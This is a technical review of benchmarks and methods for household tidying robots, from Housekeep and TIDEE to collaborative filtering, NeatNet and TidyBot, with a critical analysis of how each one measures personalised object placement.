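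These scores are now a historical baseline, but they show how much the choice of measure matters. With familiar kinds of objects, the oracle beat the 2022 robot by 0.70 on object success but by only 0.26 on soft object success, where the robot scored 0.39. Soft object success gave the robot partial credit for places that a minority of workers liked and reduced the oracle's credit for places that a minority disliked. A researcher who looked only at object success would overestimate how much better the oracle's house would seem to a randomly chosen worker.

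### Later work treats the crowd as a household

Housekeep's labels have since been used to test personalisation, although they do not distinguish between households. In *LLM-Personalize*, Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) try to adapt a language-model planner to household preferences. Their opening example is of one household that wants a coffee mug on the dining table and another that wants it in a kitchen cabinet. However, they train and test the planner on Housekeep, where both households would receive the same label.

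The planner works from a written description of the rooms, receptacles and objects that the robot has seen so far. It produces a list of steps, such as going to a pan and picking it up, and makes a new plan when the robot has carried out those steps. Han and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate demonstrations from a program that was given the correct receptacles. They then had it try to tidy houses itself, and trained it further on the plans that earned a positive reward. The robot received +1 for placing an object correctly and −1 for picking up an object that was already in a correct place. In both stages, the votes of Housekeep's workers determined what was correct.

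Han and colleagues tested the planner in four simulated houses and report an increase of more than 30% in success rate over earlier language-model planners. This is good evidence that training can make a planner follow a particular placement standard, and the method should work just as well with rewards from one real family. But the experiment never required the planner to put the same mug in different places for different families, so a planner that had learned only the crowd's standard would get full credit for personalisation.

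Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, note that none of the three datasets they use, including Housekeep, contains one user's coherent preferences across all tasks. They therefore construct such a user from the crowd's labels. For each kind of object, they count how often each type of receptacle appears as acceptable in episodes from four of the simulated houses, and they take the most frequent type as the user's preference. For example, their user keeps pans in the top cabinet.

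In each test question, a language model chooses among eight receptacles. One is the preferred type, up to four are others that the annotators accepted, and the rest are unacceptable. The model earns credit only for choosing the preferred one. A robot that puts the pan in another place approved by most annotators therefore succeeds in the original Housekeep benchmark but fails in the converted one, even though both use the same annotators' answers.

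Without any information about the user, four language models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano) averaged 28.0%. A random choice among eight receptacles would score 12.5%. A model that recognised all the acceptable receptacles but guessed which one the user preferred would score 20% if there were five and 50% if there were two. The result is therefore consistent with models that can identify the acceptable receptacles but not the user's preferred one, although other mixtures of mistakes could produce the same average.

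Hyk and Saisubramanian's method, CLIPR, asks the user questions and turns the answers into a short list of written rules. In these tests another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the user and answered from the fixed profile. CLIPR raised average accuracy to 47.8%. Results varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 15.3 percentage points. Information about the user helped, but on average the models still chose the wrong receptacle more than half the time.

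The artificial user may be partly responsible. CLIPR scored 83.3% on a set of kitchen tasks for which the researchers had written the user's preferences as 57 rules. The Housekeep user is a list of the most common answers, chosen separately for each object, and the list may follow no simple principle. The kitchen tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. A type of receptacle could also have the highest count partly because it is common in the four houses, rather than because more workers favoured it.

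Hyk and Saisubramanian say that their experiment measures whether a method can recover a known profile, not whether that profile resembles a real person's preferences. The user in their experiment is consistent, unlike the crowd, but is also as conventional as the data allow. A method that does well for this user might still fail for someone with unusual habits, such as keeping pans in the oven.

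### Standards from designers and annotators

Other benchmarks set the correct placements without a crowd vote. *TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022) treated the default rooms of AI2-THOR, a household simulator, as tidy. The designers of those rooms had decided where each object went. The researchers created a mess by dropping or pushing objects, and trained their robot on the original arrangements to recognise what was out of place and predict a suitable receptacle.

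In TIDEE's evaluation, people saw two placements of the same object and chose the more plausible one. The robot did not have to restore the original room, because an object may have several plausible locations. Evaluators preferred TIDEE's choice 54.3% of the time over a version that always used the most common receptacle for that type of object, and 34% of the time over the designers' placement. A robot whose choices were as good as the designers' would score 50% in the second comparison.

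The narrow win over the most common receptacle suggests that, at least to the evaluators, looking at the particular object and room added little to a simple rule. It also suggests that plausibility doesn't distinguish well between two options that both make sense. And the evaluators, like Housekeep's workers, were judging a room that belonged to nobody. But Sarch and colleagues showed that a user could change the robot's idea of what was out of place. After they trained it briefly on a sentence that marked an alarm clock on a desk as misplaced, its estimated probability that such a clock was out of place rose from about 0.1 to between 0.62 and 0.76 in three test rooms.

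*RoboTidy* criticises methods that learn typical placements by averaging across users. Its own answer key gives each object a ranked set of acceptable containers. Annotators chose and ranked these based on the object's material or size, its function, safety and hygiene, so a sharp tool belongs in a closed container and clean clothes belong in a wardrobe. They fixed the answers before testing began. The accuracy score accepts any container in the set, so a robot can ignore the ranking without losing points.

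This answer key reflects the annotators' judgments rather than a particular resident's, and the results suggest that general knowledge is enough to match most of it. The benchmark's own method, which uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, placed 92.7% of objects acceptably with no examples and 94.6% with two examples per container. The average for TidyBot's method fell from 90.7% to 85.7% when it received examples. If the examples had revealed preferences that common sense couldn't predict, they should have helped more. The test was also fairly easy in that each scene offered only two to five containers.

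In Housekeep, a majority of ten workers decides where objects belong. In TIDEE, a simulator's designers decide first and then a few evaluators, while in RoboTidy the decision is made by annotators who follow written criteria. Housekeep has the advantage of a record of how many people disagreed. An answer key that only lists containers as acceptable or unacceptable can't show whether nearly everyone would accept a placement or just over half.

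### What a majority is good for

The strongest practical argument for Housekeep's standard is that it requires no input from the owner. A robot on its first day in a home has no examples to learn from, and asking about every object would make it a poor helper. Common sense can at least keep it from making obvious mistakes, such as putting laundry in the dishwasher.

With a shared standard, researchers can test whether a robot's common sense extends to things it hasn't encountered. Kant and colleagues trained the robot on eight of their 19 broad groups of objects, such as cutlery and packaged food, and tested it on nine others, including fruit, tools and toys. They also kept some of the 14 houses out of training. Object success fell from 0.30 on familiar groups to 0.23 on unfamiliar ones, which reflected how well the robot coped with new kinds of objects. If every test house had followed a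 different owner's wishes, the researchers would have had trouble telling a failure to generalise from a lack of information about the owner.

Kant and colleagues give Housekeep's purpose in the paper's subtitle, which describes tidying with commonsense reasoning. But they also call the labels "human preferences", which makes it easier to mistake the benchmark for a test of personalisation. The labels record what a group of Mechanical Turk workers thought likely, and the majority view might differ among workers from another country.

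How far a robot should rely on the majority depends on the object. For a hammer, most people's answer is a good first guess. For fruit or medicine, the workers disagreed enough that their majority choice is a much weaker guide to the next household. This difference is visible in the workers' individual votes but not in a benchmark that reports only object success.

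## How can a robot predict one person's placements from other people's?

Housekeep's individual votes show how much people disagree about where an object belongs, but not where a new owner would want it. *Collaborative filtering* can help a robot guess by predicting a person's preferences from those of people with similar tastes, as online shops and film services do to make recommendations. If a robot sees that someone keeps pasta next to rice, it can check what else people with that habit tend to keep together.

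In *Robot, Organize my Shelves!* (2015), Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues applied the idea to groceries and toys. They followed it with a longer paper, *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015), and a journal version in 2016.

### Filling the gaps in a table of ratings

"The third shelf from the top" in one home may have no counterpart in another, so Abdo and colleagues worked with pairs of objects instead of exact places. A rating of 1 means a person wants two objects on the same shelf, and 0 means the person wants them apart. In the grocery survey, people could also answer "maybe", which counted as 0.5. The survey asked people what they would do themselves, whereas Housekeep's instructions asked what was likely in a clean house.

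The ratings form a table with a row for each pair and a column for each user. Most cells are empty because nobody rates every pair. A robot can start a new user's column by looking at their shelves, entering 1 for each pair it finds together and 0 for each pair it finds apart, or it can ask the user. To fill the remaining cells, the researchers used *matrix factorisation*, which describes each row and each column by a few numbers and combines them into a prediction. For pair i and user j, the predicted rating is:

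r̂ᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ

Here μ is the average of all known ratings. The pair bias bᵢ is high for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and low for pairs such as sugar and tuna. The user bias bⱼ is high for someone who puts things together more readily than average. The factors sᵢ and tⱼ are short lists of numbers. Multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives a correction for how well the pair suits this user's way of organising.

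The example below has three invented users and only one factor. Anna stores similar foods together, while Ben stores foods together if he uses them together. Carla has rated only two pairs.

| Pair | Anna | Ben | Carla | Pair bias | Pair factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt and pepper | 1 | 1 | ? | +0.4 | 0 |
| Pasta and rice | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | +1 |
| Pasta and tomato sauce | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |
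| Tea and sugar | 0 | 1 | ? | −0.1 | −1 |

The ten known ratings average 0.6. With user factors of 0.5 for Anna, −0.5 for Ben and 0.5 for Carla, and user biases of 0, the formula reproduces all ten. Ben's rating of pasta and rice, for instance, comes out as 0.6 − 0.1 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. Carla's missing ratings are:

Salt and pepper: 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 + (0 × 0.5) = 1

Tea and sugar: 0.6 − 0.1 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

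Carla has the same factor as Anna because their ratings match so far, so the formula predicts that she keeps tea and sugar apart, as Anna does. A predictor that ignored the user would average Anna's and Ben's ratings. It would also give 1 for salt and pepper, but 0.5 for tea and sugar, which matches neither Anna's rating nor Ben's.

A program has to find the biases and factors from the known ratings. It searches for the values that minimise this sum over those ratings:

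Σ [eᵢⱼ² + (λ/2)(bᵢ² + bⱼ² + ‖sᵢ‖² + ‖tⱼ‖²)]

The error eᵢⱼ is the difference between the known rating and the prediction. The rest penalizes large values, with strength λ, to keep the program from overfitting to a few ratings. Abdo and colleagues used three factors. The factors have no preset meanings, but some of the resulting patterns are easy to interpret. In the grocery data, the pairs most like pasta and tomato sauce included pancakes and maple syrup, and cereal and honey, which people also eat together.

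### From pairs to shelves

Predicted ratings can conflict. Someone may want pasta on the same shelf as rice and as tomato sauce, but want the rice and the sauce apart, and no arrangement satisfies all three. The researchers therefore treat the objects as a network in which the link between two objects is as strong as their predicted rating. They divide the network into groups, one per shelf, cutting as little total link strength as possible. An exact solution generally takes too long to compute, so they use *spectral clustering*, an approximation that gives objects coordinates so that strongly linked ones are close together, then groups neighbours. The same step estimates how many shelves to use.

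The method predicts which objects share a shelf. If the tea is already on a shelf, the robot can put the coffee there, but in an empty cupboard the ratings don't help it choose between the top and bottom shelves.

Nobody has rated an object that is new to the system, so the researchers used the product categories of online shops to find similar objects. They calculate the similarity of two products by dividing the depth of their lowest shared category in the category tree by the average depth of the two products. In their example, canned tuna is two levels below the top and canned beans are three. Their lowest shared category, canned foods, is one level down, so their similarity is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The program then uses ratings of similar objects to make predictions. To predict whether a user wants salt next to coffee, it can use that user's rating for pepper and coffee.

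### Tests with groceries and toys

In a survey about groceries, 1,284 people recruited online each rated 28 to 36 of 179 pairs drawn from 22 types of item. The survey collected about 16% of all possible ratings. In each of 50 test rounds, Abdo and colleagues picked 50 users, kept up to 20 of each user's ratings and hid the rest. They counted a prediction as correct if it rounded to the rating the user had given.

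The researchers report an F-score. For each possible answer ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), it combines the share of a program's predictions of that answer that are right with the share of real answers of that kind that it finds. A perfect score is 1. With 20 known ratings, collaborative filtering scored 0.63, and a predictor that gave every user the average rating for each pair scored 0.45. Collaborative filtering scored 0.60 with answers to only eight questions. To choose them, the researchers sorted the pairs into groups with similar factors and asked about one pair from each group, so that the questions covered different kinds of preference.

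With an F-score of 0.63, many predictions were still wrong, but most of the errors were between "maybe" and either "yes" or "no", and few were between "yes" and "no". Some of the errors may come from careless survey answers, which no method could predict.

The toy test produced much higher scores from far fewer people. Fifteen participants sorted 26 toys into up to six boxes. The program's F-score was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.89 for the average. When the program knew 300 of a person's 325 pair ratings, it reproduced the contents of every box for 80% of arrangements, compared with 56–58% for the average. With 100 known ratings, it did so for 55%.

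These toy results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers made 50 partial copies of each participant's 325 ratings to get a larger table, with 78 ratings chosen at random for each copy. They describe hiding answers in the column being tested, but the same person's other copies together contained nearly all of those answers. If those copies stayed in the table, the program could have scored well by matching copies of the same person, without learning anything from other people.

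The researchers also tried the method on a real robot. Fifteen people arranged 17 groceries on up to six shelves. In each of 25 runs, the researchers recreated one person's shelves, removed two objects at random and had the robot put them back. The robot chose the correct shelf for 41 of the 50 objects (82%). In each run, it had the other 15 objects already in place to guide it, and the researchers told it what they were.

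Results got worse when fewer objects were in place. The longer paper by Abdo and colleagues reports that when more than 11 of the 17 objects were missing, average ratings produced fewer shelf errors than collaborative filtering. A robot that has seen where someone puts only five groceries has too little information to tell which earlier users that person resembles, so it does better to follow the average.

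### NeatNet turns a user into a short vector

Pair ratings can't describe how someone sets a table, because all the objects share one surface. *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) introduced NeatNet, which predicts coordinates for each object. Its *encoder* turns a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers, called the user vector, and its *decoder* uses that vector to predict positions for a list of objects.

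The encoder first represents the scene as a *graph*, a set of points joined by links. Each point represents an object and has numbers for its identity and position. The identity numbers are a *word embedding*, a list of numbers that a language program has learned for the object's name from a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "salt" and "pepper", get similar numbers, so NeatNet can place objects that were not in its training data.

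A *graph neural network* then updates each object's numbers using those of the other objects in the scene:

hᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W xⱼ

Here xⱼ holds the numbers for object j, W is a table of weights learned in training, and αᵢⱼ sets how much object j matters to object i. The weight αᵢⱼ is also learned, so the network can learn that a fork's position depends more on the plate than on the cup. The encoder adds up the updated numbers and passes the total through further layers to produce the user vector. If the person has arranged several scenes, it averages the resulting vectors.

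Kapelyukh and Johns trained the encoder and decoder together as a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and learns to rebuild it. Training minimises the squared distance between the rebuilt and real positions, plus a penalty for user vectors that stray from a bell curve centred on zero. Each user vector is too short to list every position, so the network has to store patterns that affect many objects. When the researchers limited the vector to two numbers and plotted them for the dining table, left-handed and right-handed users formed separate clusters.

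### What eight users thought of the results

Seventy-five people, recruited through social media, arranged scenes in an online simulator. In two abstract scenes they sorted coloured shapes into two lines, and the other scenes were a dining table and an office desk. Kapelyukh and Johns trained NeatNet on arrangements by 67 of these people and kept the other eight for testing. The robot tried to match each test user's preferences, and that user scored the arrangements for tidiness by those preferences, from 0 to 10.

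In the first test, NeatNet saw how a user had arranged a scene and had to rebuild it. It averaged 9.0 on the dining table and desk, while putting each object at its average position among the training users scored only 2.3. This large gap may overstate how much personalisation helps, because averaging coordinates is a poor way to place objects without considering the user. If half of the people put the fork on the left of the plate and half put it on the right, the average position is on the plate.

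The researchers also built a better user-blind method, Pose-Graph. It learns the typical distances between objects from the training users and searches for the most likely complete arrangement. It scored 7.4 out of 10 on the same two scenes, about 1.6 points below NeatNet. All eight users ranked NeatNet's arrangement higher.

In another test, the researchers hid one object on the dining table and measured how far the prediction fell from where the user had put it. The average errors, in centimetres, were:

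| Hidden object | NeatNet | Average position | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 1.2 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| Knife | 1.4 | 13.5 | 16.0 |
| Cup | 5.7 | 11.4 | 26.7 |
| Plate | 2.0 | 1.6 | 7.1 |

For the plate, the average position was slightly more accurate than NeatNet's prediction, presumably because almost everyone puts the plate in the same spot. For the fork, the average was hardly better than chance. Information about the user helped where people differed, as it did for tea and sugar in the small table above.

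NeatNet also predicted how users would arrange one abstract scene from their arrangement of the other. It scored 9.65, while copying a randomly chosen training user scored 5.88. The task was easy because people sorted the shapes either by colour or by form, and one example was enough to tell which. A preference for sorting by colour is much less useful for predicting where someone keeps household items such as medicine.

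### Similar people and the same furniture

Both methods assume that a new user resembles earlier ones. Abdo and colleagues state that the training users must be "representative of the new user". The factors can mix several patterns, so the new user doesn't need an exact match in the data, but the data must contain those patterns. More users help with this, and in the grocery test, predictions for an object improved steadily as the researchers added users who had rated it.

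The methods also need data that fit the new home. All of NeatNet's users arranged the same table and the same desk, and a fork's coordinates on one table are of little use on a table of another shape. Few kitchens are alike, so most homes would have no such data. This helps explain why NeatNet and Abdo's method each reached a placement accuracy of only 0.28 in familiar types of environment when Ramachandruni and Chernova tested them in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), which introduced PARSEC.

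In *Learning User's Preferred Household Organization via Collaborative Filtering Methods*, Brawner and Littman (2016) tried to predict the exact locations people would choose for items in kitchens that the training users had never seen. Online workers assigned 111 common items to numbered drawers, cabinets and other places in one of four kitchen diagrams, with about 25 workers per kitchen. The researchers trained their programs on three kitchens and tested them on the fourth, counting a prediction as correct if it matched the worker's choice.

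With no information about the new user, the researchers' version of Abdo's method did no better than random guessing. Another collaborative filter still got a significant fraction of placements right when it was told whether each location was a drawer, a counter, a refrigerator and so on. Without those descriptions, it also did no better than chance. People's kitchens have different layouts, but most people agree that some foods belong in a refrigerator, and a program can apply this shared knowledge, called a population norm, to a new kitchen.

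### Someone unlike everyone in the data

Suppose we add a fourth user, Dana, to the small table. Like Anna and Carla, she keeps pasta with rice and away from tomato sauce, but she keeps sugar beside the tea. Her first two ratings are identical to Carla's, so the formula also predicts 0 for tea and sugar. This prediction is as wrong as it can be, and the robot could not have foreseen the error from her earlier ratings.

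If the robot asks Dana about tea and sugar, it can follow her answer for that pair, but the formula can't learn from it properly. Pasta and tomato sauce have the same bias and factor as tea and sugar, so the formula must give any user the same prediction for both pairs. Dana's real ratings are 0 and 1, so the best compromise is 0.5 for each. The robot would then be less sure about the sauce, which it had right, and about similar pairs it hasn't asked about.

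Adding factors could separate the two pairs, but only if enough people in the data share Dana's habit. Researchers who study recommendations use the term *grey sheep* for people whose tastes only partly match those of any group. In *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations Provided to Grey Sheep Users?*, Gras, Brun and Boyer (2017) tested standard matrix factorisation on about 20 million film ratings. Its median error was 1.18 stars for the 6% of users with the most unusual ratings, against 0.78 for everyone else. The unusual users had rated 103 films each on average, so the program wasn't short of information about them.

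Gras and colleagues blame the way the program learns. It minimises the total error over all users, and bad predictions for one rare user barely raise that total. The researchers could improve predictions for most grey sheep by changing how the program used their ratings in training, but this requires a collection large enough to contain many such people. *Using Outlier Detection to Identify Grey-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems*, a 2025 comparison, still lists grey sheep among notable challenges for collaborative filtering. The size of the effect could be quite different for shelves, because Abdo and colleagues, like Kapelyukh and Johns, report averages over their test users, which don't show how much worse the predictions are for unusual people.

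NeatNet could also fail an unusual user by correcting placements that were deliberate. Some test users scored its rebuilt version of their scene higher than the original. Kapelyukh and Johns explain that NeatNet uses patterns learned from other people to correct small errors in how a user placed things. This helps if the user left a knife crooked by accident. But if someone deliberately keeps the fork and knife on the same side of the plate and none of the 67 training users did, NeatNet has no way to distinguish the habit from a mistake, and may well change it.

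A robot may serve an unusual owner better by ignoring other people and working only from the owner's own arrangement. In NeatNet's first test, a program that copied the user's example averaged 8.5 over the four scenes, against 8.8 for NeatNet. But copying can't place an object that the owner has never placed. Given a new laptop to place at a desk, one program put it beside the most similar object the user owned, a desktop computer, which left the laptop under the desk and scored 1.7. Averaging the positions of the three most similar objects, still without any information from other users, raised the score to 7.8, compared with 9.2 for NeatNet.

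## What can TidyBot infer from a few examples?

The TidyBot system of Wu and colleagues uses a language model to turn a few written examples from the owner into a general rule. The model has already learned from large amounts of text how objects relate to one another, so TidyBot needs no extra training and, unlike collaborative filtering, no arrangements from other users.

### From four garments to a rule

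In the paper's main example, the owner keeps a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. TidyBot lists the objects and receptacles in Python-style code, with one command for each placement. The last line is an unfinished comment, which the language model completes by summarising that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. Wu and colleagues chose this format because language models learn from a lot of code and because other software can easily read the output. The prompt also includes a few worked examples, which are the same for every user.

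In the second step, the model receives the summary, the receptacles and a list of new objects, but not the original placements. It writes a command for each new object. In the example, it sends black socks and navy socks to the closet, and a white shirt and a beige shirt to the drawer. The same two steps can also teach the robot how to handle objects, for instance that it should set shirts down but may toss socks.

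Four placements can fit more than one rule. An owner who keeps dark shirts in the closet and all other clothes in the drawer could have given the same examples, but would want the black socks somewhere else. The table compares the two rules with what the language model did in another of the paper's illustrations, where it had no examples and had to rely on common sense.

| New object | Light in drawer, dark in closet | Dark shirts in closet, the rest in drawer | Common sense alone |
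|---|---|---|---|
| Black socks | Closet | Drawer | Drawer |
| White shirt | Drawer | Drawer | Closet |
| Navy socks | Closet | Drawer | Drawer |
| Beige shirt | Drawer | Drawer | Closet |

Keeping socks in a drawer and shirts in a closet is sensible, but it is wrong for all four garments if the owner sorts by colour. The examples rule out that arrangement because the yellow shirt is in the drawer. They don't show which of the two rules the owner had in mind, so the language model has to guess.

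### The rule also tells the camera what to look for

To apply a written rule, the robot must be able to tell which objects it covers. TidyBot therefore has the language model extract the categories from its summary, in this case light-coloured and dark-coloured clothing. These become the labels for CLIP, an image model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The robot drives up to an object, takes a close-up photograph and picks the label that matches best. The rule then gives the receptacle. CLIP only has to classify navy socks as light or dark, without recognising them as navy socks.

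Wu and colleagues measured how much the short list of labels helps, using 222 photographs from their robot trials. CLIP identified 95.5% of the objects correctly when it chose among the summary's categories. Its accuracy fell to 70.7% with the names of all the objects in the scene, and to 52.3% with the names from every scene. Much of the benefit comes from having only two to five options. CLIP's most common mistake was to label something in the background. It also tended to match single words, so the label "white socks" could match almost anything white, a particular problem for an owner who sorts by colour.

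The labels are only as detailed as the rule. If the rule sends mugs to the kitchen cabinet, CLIP has no label for the souvenir mug that the owner keeps on a bookshelf, and the robot will put it in the cabinet with the others. Some rules also depend on things a photograph doesn't show. *From Templates to Natural Language* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) reproduces a human-written rule from TidyBot's benchmark that puts heavy items on the left shelf and light items on the right. A robot following it would have to guess an object's weight from its appearance.

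### Ninety-six written scenarios

Wu and colleagues wrote a text-only benchmark to test the language model separately from the robot. It has 96 scenarios, 24 each for living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles, with two example placements and two test placements per receptacle. The full benchmark has 672 of each. The model is given the examples and predicts where the test objects go.

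The scenarios sort objects in several ways, and one scenario can combine more than one of them:

- In 86 scenarios, objects go by general *category*, such as clothes in one place and toys in another.
- In 31, a *subcategory* has its own place, such as shirts on the sofa and other clothes in the closet.
- In 27, objects go by an *attribute*, such as plastic or metal.
- In 24, they go by *function*, such as winter clothes or summer clothes.
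- In 17, *multiple categories* share a receptacle, such as books and toys on one shelf.

The researchers calculated placement accuracy for each scenario and averaged the results. Except where noted, they used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from late 2022.

| Method | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|
| Language model with common sense only | 45.6% |
| Most similar example, by WordNet | 67.5% |
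| Most similar example, by RoBERTa | 77.8% |
| Language model with examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| Most similar example, by CLIP | 83.7% |
| Language model with its own summary (TidyBot) | 91.2% |
| Language model with a human-written summary | 97.5% |

The three "most similar example" methods put each new object wherever the most similar example went. One measures similarity with WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings. The other two use RoBERTa and CLIP to convert the objects' names into numbers and compare those. The CLIP version beat a language model that placed new objects directly from the examples, without summarizing them first. TidyBot's lead over the best simple alternative, CLIP, is therefore 7.5 percentage points, smaller than its 12.7-point lead over that language model.

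### What a summary adds and what it loses

Wu and colleagues found that without a summary, the language model usually chose sensible places that didn't always fit the user's preferences. In the clothing illustration, it put the black socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet, just as it had with no examples. Writing the rule first made the model use the examples. The researchers connect this with other evidence that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. Many current models do this without being asked, so a separate summary may help less today.

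The model misplaced 2.5% of the new objects when it used human-written summaries, compared with 8.8% when it wrote its own. Most of TidyBot's errors on the benchmark therefore seem to come from inferring the wrong rule rather than misapplying a good one. The 2.5% figure may overstate how well a person could infer a rule from the examples alone, because the people who wrote the summaries may also have written the scenarios and already known the intended rule.

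The most common bad summary just listed the example objects, which doesn't help with placing new ones. Others merged receptacles, so that a top drawer and a bottom drawer both became "drawers" and the summary no longer specified which one to use. TidyBot scored lowest on scenarios that sorted objects by attribute (85.6%) and highest on those that sorted them by function (93.9%).

Summaries also lose information about objects the owner has already placed. When Wu and colleagues asked TidyBot to place the example objects again, it got 91.8% right, hardly better than its score on new ones. An owner who had said where the black shirt goes would be annoyed to find it somewhere else. The robot could avoid this by keeping the original list and using the rule only for objects that aren't on it. It would then also handle exceptions such as the souvenir mug correctly, if the owner had mentioned the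 mug and the camera could recognise it.

The benchmark favours summaries because each of its scenarios follows a consistent way of sorting. Real homes contain exceptions, gifts and things that people never got round to moving. Hyk and Saisubramanian's CLIPR also did much better when the user's preferences came from written rules. If an owner's placements follow no short rule, summarising them could discard the details that matter.

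Giving the examples may also take more work than "a few" suggests. *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes collecting examples for each scene as tedious. The paper's benchmark has 188 receptacles in eight simulated homes, or about 24 per home. At TidyBot's rate of two examples per receptacle, the owner of such a home would have to describe nearly 50 placements. The owner could probably skip some, because one rule may cover several cupboards, but TidyBot's benchmark provides examples for every receptacle, so it doesn't test how well the method works when some receptacles have none.

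### Common sense against chance

The language model placed 45.6% of the new objects correctly when it had only the objects and the receptacles. To interpret this figure, we need to know how well a random guess would do. The average scenario has seven test objects (672 divided by 96) and two per receptacle, which means 3.5 receptacles. If every scenario had exactly 3.5, guessing would be right 1/3.5 of the time, or about 29%. Because the number of receptacles varies, the true figure is at least that high:

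average of (1/k) ≥ 1 / (average of k) = 1/3.5 ≈ 0.29

Here k is the number of receptacles in a scenario. Guessing would score highest, at 35%, if half of the scenarios had two receptacles and half had five. Common sense therefore beat chance by 11 to 17 percentage points. A model that placed about a fifth of the objects correctly and guessed the rest would have done equally well.

The 45.6% measures how closely the model's common sense matches the rules in these scenarios, so it doesn't show that common sense fails in more than half of real cases. Wu and colleagues deliberately included a variety of preferences, and they attribute the low score to that variety. Some preferences can't be guessed from common sense, such as whether heavy items belong on the left shelf or the right one. More scenarios like that would have moved the score towards chance, while more in which clothes go in the laundry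 basket and toys go in the toy box would have raised it.

Scores depend heavily on which placements count as correct. On RoboTidy, a newer model placed more than nine in ten objects acceptably without any examples. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference is probably because RoboTidy's correct answers follow common sense and TidyBot's often don't.

The comparison within TidyBot's benchmark is more informative. The same model went from 45.6% to 91.2% on the same objects once it had the examples, which is strong evidence that a language model can infer a preference from a few placements when they follow a rule. Knowing where things usually go also seems to be a different skill from inferring a particular person's rule. PaLM 540B, a Google model, scored slightly higher than text-davinci-003 on common sense (49.6%) but much lower with summaries (75.7%), especially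 in scenarios with many receptacles.

### Forty people judge someone else's preference

A benchmark can have answers that nobody else would infer from its examples, as the black socks illustrate. Wu and colleagues checked for this in a study of 40 people from their own institutions. In each of 24 scenarios, every participant saw the example placements and two sets of placements for the new objects, one from TidyBot and one from the CLIP method, without knowing which was which. They then chose the set that fitted the examples better or called the two equal.

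Participants preferred TidyBot's placements 46.9% of the time and CLIP's 19.1% of the time. The remaining 34.1% were ties, some of which the researchers recorded automatically because both methods had produced identical placements. Participants preferred TidyBot most often, 60.0% of the time, in scenarios where objects were sorted by function. The CLIP method tends to sort by type of object, so it might store dress trousers with sweatpants even when the examples separate formal clothes from casual ones.

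The researchers also worked out which method was closer to the benchmark's answers in each scenario. Participants' choices matched this result 82.2% of the time, or 95.4% if a tie counts as agreement, so people seldom preferred the set that the benchmark scored lower. This is reassuring about the benchmark's answers, but participants compared only two options and had no way to object if both methods put the black socks in the same wrong place.

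The participants were *proxy raters*, people other than the owner who judge whether an arrangement fits the owner's preferences, though in this case there was no owner. A participant who would never sort clothes by colour could still see that the clothes in the examples were sorted that way, and choose the matching set. The 82.2% therefore measures how well people's reading of a stated preference agrees with the benchmark. It doesn't show that TidyBot would put away 82.2% of the participants' own belongings correctly, or even that they would like the results. NeatNet's eight test users, by contrast, scored arrangements by their own preferences.

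Researchers could test TidyBot in the same way by asking people where they put a few things in their own homes, having TidyBot predict where their other things go, and asking them to mark the mistakes. Participants could then reject a placement that fitted their examples but wasn't what they wanted.

### Where the robot went wrong

Wu and colleagues also built the robot, an arm on a wheeled base, and tested it in eight scenarios in a real room. Each scenario had ten objects on the floor and two to five receptacles, and the robot attempted it three times. As in the benchmark, the preferences were written examples. The robot put 85.0% of the 240 objects into the correct receptacle, taking 15 to 20 seconds for each.

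The researchers reported the success rate at every stage, which makes it possible to estimate what caused the 36 failures:

| Stage | Success rate | Objects that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the object on the floor | 92.5% of 240 | 18 |
| Identify its category | 95.5% of the 222 found | 10 |
| Choose the receptacle and whether to place or toss | 100% of the 222 found | 0 |
| Carry out the movement | 96.2% of the 222 found | About 8 |

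About 28 of the failures were perception errors and eight were handling errors. None came from choosing the wrong receptacle for the category CLIP assigned. Better cameras, image models and grippers could therefore have prevented most of these failures, but they wouldn't help a robot that had learned the wrong rule.

The perfect score for choosing receptacles is weaker evidence than it seems. The language model had already written a summary that assigned each category to a receptacle, so at this stage it only had to look up the category in that summary. The score does suggest that the summaries in these scenarios were good, but there were only eight scenarios, and the repeated runs used the same preferences. If summaries had caused as many errors as in the text benchmark, the robot would have put away only about 78% of the objects correctly (0.850 × 0.912).

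The room was also easier to tidy than a home. Overhead cameras tracked the robot and located the objects, and the researchers had entered the positions of the receptacles in advance. The robot couldn't drive over objects, so it would have struggled in a very cluttered room. These simplifications are reasonable in a test of whether the whole system works, but the 85.0% result is weak evidence of how the robot would do in a busy family's kitchen, where it would also have to open cupboards and find room on full shelves.

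### What newer models change

The main results come from text-davinci-003, a model that is now nearly four years old. OpenAI no longer offers it, according to a user's post on the company's forum, *After text-davinci-003 was cancelled, new model doesn't work*. The study therefore can't be repeated exactly, although researchers can run its public benchmark with other models. The choice of model made a large difference in the original study. Two older, related models scored 75.7% and 83.2%, largely because they were more likely to list the example objects instead of summarising them.

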